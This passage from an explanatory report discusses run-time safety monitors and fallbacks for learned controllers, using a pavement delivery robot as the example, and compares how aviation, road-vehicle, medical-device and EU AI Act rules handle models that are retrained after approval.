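The method also assumes that stopping in an excluded situation is safe and that new conditions fit the existing categories. If the delivery robot's categories described only crowds and speeds, ice would affect the model only after it had caused more close passes.

### Interventions that hide a worsening policy

A bad update can go unnoticed when the supervisor works well. If the nightly training makes the planner drive at people, the robot brakes each time and the record shows no violations, but the danger has increased because each takeover is another chance for the fallback to fail. Suppose the fallback fails once in 10,000 takeovers, perhaps because of a sensor fault. Going from one takeover a day to fifty would then change the average time between failures from 27 years to 200 days.

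The makers can detect the problem by counting takeovers as well as violations. They can also replay recorded crossings through each candidate, count the commands the monitor would have rejected, and include that count in the acceptance test.

How a controller learns from interventions also affects whether it keeps proposing unrecoverable actions. Phan and colleagues trained controllers to balance a pendulum in two ways. In one, the fallback replaced each unrecoverable action, and the controller learned from the replacement. In the other, the controller received a penalty for its own proposal, and the fallback ended the run safely. When tested without correction from 1,000 starting points, the controllers trained on replacements proposed an unrecoverable action in every run, while those trained with penalties never did. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate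 and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) nevertheless favours retraining on the fallback's actions after a takeover, because this is more efficient and requires no simulation.

*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) argues that dependence on the supervisor may be acceptable if the supervisor always stays on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) goes further and proves that a policy trained behind a filter can eventually perform as well as one trained to account for the safety constraints, if the same filter remains in use. Under either position, a robot's clean record would not justify loosening the filter, since the filter may be the reason for that record.

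The other common complaint is that the robot will freeze or keep switching between controllers. In a busy square, someone will nearly always be within 4.30 metres, so a fallback that only brakes would leave the robot stationary for most of the day. Capping the speed and fitting the regions to the route both help, but the robot must still allow for anyone nearby suddenly walking straight towards it.

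Rapid switching is easier to prevent. The monitor can wait to return control until the system is well inside the recoverable region. The delivery robot's monitor could switch to the fallback at a gap of 4.30 metres and wait for a gap of six metres before switching back. Nesti and colleagues also controlled a pendulum, where the fallback took over when an instability score reached 1 and handed back control only once the score fell below 0.1. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) instead keep the fallback in charge for a minimum time.

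Stopping can be dangerous. A delivery robot that brakes halfway across tram tracks keeps its distance from pedestrians but may be hit by a tram. It would need a second fallback that drives it clear of the tracks. The monitor would have to let the robot leave the kerb only when that fallback could complete the crossing if the learned planner failed on the way.

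## What regulators and standards accept for systems that keep learning

Even if engineers are convinced that a fixed monitor keeps a changing planner safe, an authority usually has to accept the design before the robot can work in public. Some authorities approve one version of a system, so any important change needs a new approval. Others approve a range of future changes in advance, along with the tests that each change must pass.

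### Aviation: a model frozen at approval

SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for the aviation industry, are jointly drafting the main international standard for machine learning in aircraft, designated ARP6983 and ED-324. According to their presentation to the US aviation regulator, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue covers only "non-adaptive" models trained on examples with known answers. The committee excluded online learning to limit risk. In the committee's view, a deployed model is ordinary software, whose qualification depends on whether it is correct.

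The draft also limits how much can depend on the model. Aviation engineers give software an assurance level from A to E, according to how serious a failure could be, with A the most serious. The draft goes no higher than level C, which is for failures that noticeably reduce safety margins or add to the crew's workload, so designers can't use it for software whose failure could kill people.

The committee received about 1,800 comments in its first ballot and was aiming to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's page for the working group, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. A separate report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due by the end of June 2027.

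The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also requires a frozen model. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024) covers only offline learning, which ends when development ends, and excludes online learning, which continuously updates the model with data from operation. The delivery robot's predictor stays fixed all day, but its development never ends, so it falls outside the guidance unless someone stops the automatic updates and gets each new version approved.

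EASA's initial limits and the draft standard both exclude levels A and B for aircraft, but EASA also excludes some air-traffic software that the draft would allow. Another EASA restriction affects designs that rely on run-time assurance. Aviation engineers can often give a component a lower assurance level if an independent component guards against its failures. EASA does not yet allow this reduction for items inside the learned component, so putting a verified monitor there would not make the learned controller easier to approve.

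EASA is now turning this guidance into rules. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a proposal it describes as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. According to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary for drone pilots, the proposal excludes online learning and any system whose failure could be catastrophic. The consultation has closed, and Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency is moving towards requirements for each area of aviation.

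In June 2026 EASA also released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper. EASA's announcement (2026) lists reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation as additions, including operations in which the human user is remote or absent. It doesn't mention learning in operation. Covering reinforcement learning doesn't imply accepting online learning, because engineers can train a policy by trial and error in a simulator and then freeze it.

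Aircraft makers can still change a frozen model. Under the EU's general certification rules, an approved design organisation can approve minor changes itself, while major changes normally need EASA's approval. A change is minor only if it has no appreciable effect on characteristics such as reliability or operation. Retraining a model to make different decisions would rarely count as minor.

EASA may be more flexible about the tools that produce a new version. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that an AI tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. By that reasoning, the robot's training software might not need qualification if a separate process fully checked every predictor it produced.

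### Retraining when every right answer is known

Such a check can be complete if engineers have a list of all the correct answers. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) demonstrates this on simplified versions of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, whose full specification is a table that gives the right advice for each situation. A neural network learns the table, and a program compares the two on every entry. Wherever the network is wrong, the program stores the right answer in a smaller table, which overrides the network during operation.

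The combined system gives the specified advice at every point on the grid, however badly the network was trained. A worse network only makes the table of exceptions larger. The version for vertical manoeuvres has about 36 million entries. At the paper's measured speed of 46 microseconds per answer, checking them all would take roughly half an hour. Restoring the guarantee after retraining would therefore add very little to the 269 hours that training takes.

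The paper argues that this meets EASA's requirement for evidence that a model works on inputs it hasn't seen, because every valid grid input has been tested. Proposed Issue 03 splits that requirement into a bound obtained before training and a check afterwards, and the method satisfies only the check. The guarantee also covers only the grid points. The system rounds real measurements to the nearest point, and the paper leaves a proof for the values in between to future work. The method can't be used for the robot's motion predictor, because there is no table of where every pedestrian will walk.

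### Road vehicles: approved software and recalls

Many countries, including the EU's members and Japan, apply UN vehicle regulations, under which an authority approves a type of vehicle before sale. UN Regulation 156, which covers software updates, requires the manufacturer to have a certified process for managing them and to assess whether each update affects an approved system. If it does, the manufacturer must go back to the approval authority, which may accept the change based on the documents alone or ask for new tests. Other updates can be released without new approval.

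The regulation also requires a register of the software behind each approval, with data for checking that the software is unchanged. A car that changed its own model weights would no longer match the register. The manufacturer could instead collect the fleet's data, retrain centrally and put the new version through the approved process, but the system would then change only when the manufacturer reissued it.

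UN Regulation 157 sets requirements for automated lane keeping. In January 2026 a UN working party agreed a draft regulation for automated driving more generally. It would require manufacturers to present a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe), pass an audit of their safety management and monitor the vehicles in use. This would give the authority more information after approval, but the rules on software updates would still apply.

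The United States does not require federal approval of vehicles before sale. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards and can generally release an update without asking the regulator. If they find a safety defect, they must notify NHTSA within five working days and recall the vehicles, even if they have already installed a software fix. Waymo's school-bus fault led to such a recall. Manufacturers must also report certain incidents involving automated driving. Since June 2025 they have had five calendar days after learning of an incident to do so, according to Mondaq's *DOT and NHTSA announce autonomous vehicle framework*.

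States can add their own permits. California's Department of Motor Vehicles has proposed rules that include a separate application for changing the operational parameters of an existing permit. Mondaq's *Californian autonomous vehicles get a revised regulatory load* reports that the proposals would also let a police officer send the manufacturer a notice of dangerous driving. For a priority notice, the manufacturer would have 24 hours to inform the department.

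### Medical devices: approving the changes in advance

In December 2022 the US Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit authority to approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission, provided it follows the plan. The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, finalised in December 2024, asks for three parts:

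1. A description of the planned modifications, which should be few and specific enough to test.
2. A protocol for making them, covering data collection, retraining, performance tests with acceptance criteria, and how the update will reach users.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of each modification and of all of them together.

The guidance covers both automatic software updates and those that people carry out. It also allows different versions at different sites, for example to suit a particular hospital's patients. The device must keep its intended use. If an update fails the agreed tests, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. A significant change outside the plan needs a new submission.

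The FDA's predetermined change control plan is the closest existing model for a robot that retrains. The FDA reviews the test for future updates before anyone knows the results, so the manufacturer can't choose an easier one after an update performs poorly. But the plan's value depends on the quality of its tests. The FDA doesn't prescribe a limit on the total chance of error across a series of updates, so the chance of accepting at least one bad update can grow with each test.

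### The EU AI Act: continued learning within documented limits

The EU AI Act also lets developers plan changes in advance. After a *substantial modification*, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment to check that it meets the Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if it affects compliance and the developer did not plan for it in the original assessment, or if it changes the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43, if a system continues to learn, changes that the developer specified at the original assessment and included in the technical documentation don't count as substantial.

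Article 15 requires developers of systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. For example, a robot might drive so close to people that they step aside, then learn from its logs that people always step aside.

The Act gives less detail than the FDA about the tests a planned change must pass. Developers also assess many high-risk systems themselves, so an authority might not see the plan before the system goes into use. If the plan described a change only as "the predictor will keep improving", which would be a poor description, an outside assessor might not find out until after an incident.

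These provisions mostly don't cover aircraft and cars, because the EU applies the Act's requirements to them through laws specific to each sector. NPA 2025-07 responds to the section containing the technical requirements, including Article 15, but the allowance for planned learning is in a different section. If 120magl's summary is right, EU aviation will therefore adopt the Act's technical requirements without that allowance.

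The Act entered into force in August 2024, but most requirements for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The original dates were 2 August 2026 for systems in listed uses, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2027 for those built into regulated products. An amending law postpones these to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Council gave it final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

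### When the authority sees the evidence

| Regime | Changes that need fresh approval | Who tests | Main evidence | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU aviation | Major design changes; learning in operation is not yet accepted | Manufacturer, with EASA reviewing | Records of the data, training and verification for the exact model | Manufacturer reports within 72 hours; EASA can order a fix or ground aircraft |
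| UN vehicle regulations | Updates that affect an approved system | Manufacturer, then an official test service if the authority asks | Audited update process, software register and any test reports | Authority can withdraw the approval |
| US road vehicles | None federally; California requires permits | Manufacturer | Manufacturer's own certification | Recall; California can suspend or restrict a permit |
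| US medical devices with a plan | Significant changes outside the plan | Manufacturer, using the agreed protocol | Results that meet the agreed criteria | Manufacturer reports deaths and serious injuries, usually within 30 days; possible recall |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Substantial modifications | Developer, or an independent body for some products | Technical documentation, including planned changes | Developer reports serious incidents, usually within 15 days, and corrects or withdraws the system |

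Manufacturers do most of the testing everywhere, but authorities get involved at different times. EASA reviews the evidence for a major change before release. The FDA can review the test plan in advance and let the manufacturer run the test. NHTSA usually examines an update only after something has gone wrong, which lets manufacturers release updates fastest, but the public may encounter a fault before the regulator does.

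### One new predictor under two regimes

A pavement robot's nightly training might produce a motion predictor that seems better at anticipating children on scooters. Neither aviation law nor medical-device law applies to the robot, but its makers could follow either approach.

Under the aviation approach, the robot would keep using its approved predictor and only collect data. For each nightly update, the makers would retrain a copy elsewhere, check that the new data represent the conditions in which the robot may operate, and repeat the verification. They would also have to verify the model in the form that runs on the robot, since converting a trained network for other hardware can change its outputs. Because each new predictor would change how the robot moves around people, it would probably count as a major change and need the authority's approval.

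Under an FDA-style plan, the makers would do most of the work before the first update. The plan might allow retraining to change the predictor's weights but not its architecture, the planner, the speed limit or the monitor. It could require testing each retrained predictor on 300 new crossings and rejecting it if a pedestrian leaves the 0.8-metre tube in more than 20 of them. If the crossings were independent, passing would give 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 10%.

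The plan should also set a separate limit for children. If children make up a tenth of pedestrians, 300 crossings include about 30 by children. To support the same 10% limit for children, the tube would have to contain all 30, since a predictor with a 10% miss rate would achieve that only about 4% of the time.

Because of policy-induced shift, recordings made with the old predictor aren't enough. The makers could have the robot drive the test crossings in a closed area using the candidate predictor, with the monitor active. If the candidate passed, they could release it without further approval. If it failed, the robot would keep the old predictor, and the makers couldn't relax the limits without a new approval.

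At thirty crossings a day, each test would take ten days, so this robot could adopt at most three new predictors a month. That is much slower than adopting one every night, but probably faster than getting a separate approval for each version. If the training also made the planner faster, the plan wouldn't cover that change, and the makers would need new approval under either approach.

### The case for freezing models, and the case against

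The SAE and EUROCAE committee has good reason to start with frozen models, because aviation's safety targets are too strict to re-establish by testing after each update. The worst failures that the draft standard covers, classed as "major", should happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours on large aircraft. By the rule of three, showing this by testing alone takes about 300,000 hours without such a failure, or 34 years of continuous flight for one aircraft. Manufacturers therefore depend heavily on evidence about how they developed a particular version, and online learning would keep replacing that version.

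Freezing also makes accidents easier to investigate, because investigators know which model was running. It also prevents the gradual decline in performance over successive approvals that Feng and colleagues found in their simulations of medical software.

In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA argued for more flexibility because its traditional approach was not designed for adaptive AI, and many changes to such software might need review before release. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019) went further in *Algorithms on regulatory lockdown in medicine*, arguing that regulators should focus more on continuously monitoring risk and less on planning for future changes to an algorithm. Even a locked algorithm can become unsafe if its patients or the data it receives change.

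The same is true of a motion predictor that is frozen in summer and still in use in winter. Slow approval can also delay repairs. A software update caused Waymo's school-bus fault, and another update fixed it. A rule that held both updates for review would have prevented the fault only if the reviewers had noticed it.

Monitoring is a weak substitute for testing when the first sign of a bad update may be an injury. For the delivery robot, the FDA's approach seems the better compromise. The monitor and the tests would stay fixed, while the predictor could change within the plan. This approach would not suit a robot that adapts mid-crossing, because people nearby would encounter each new version before anyone could test it.
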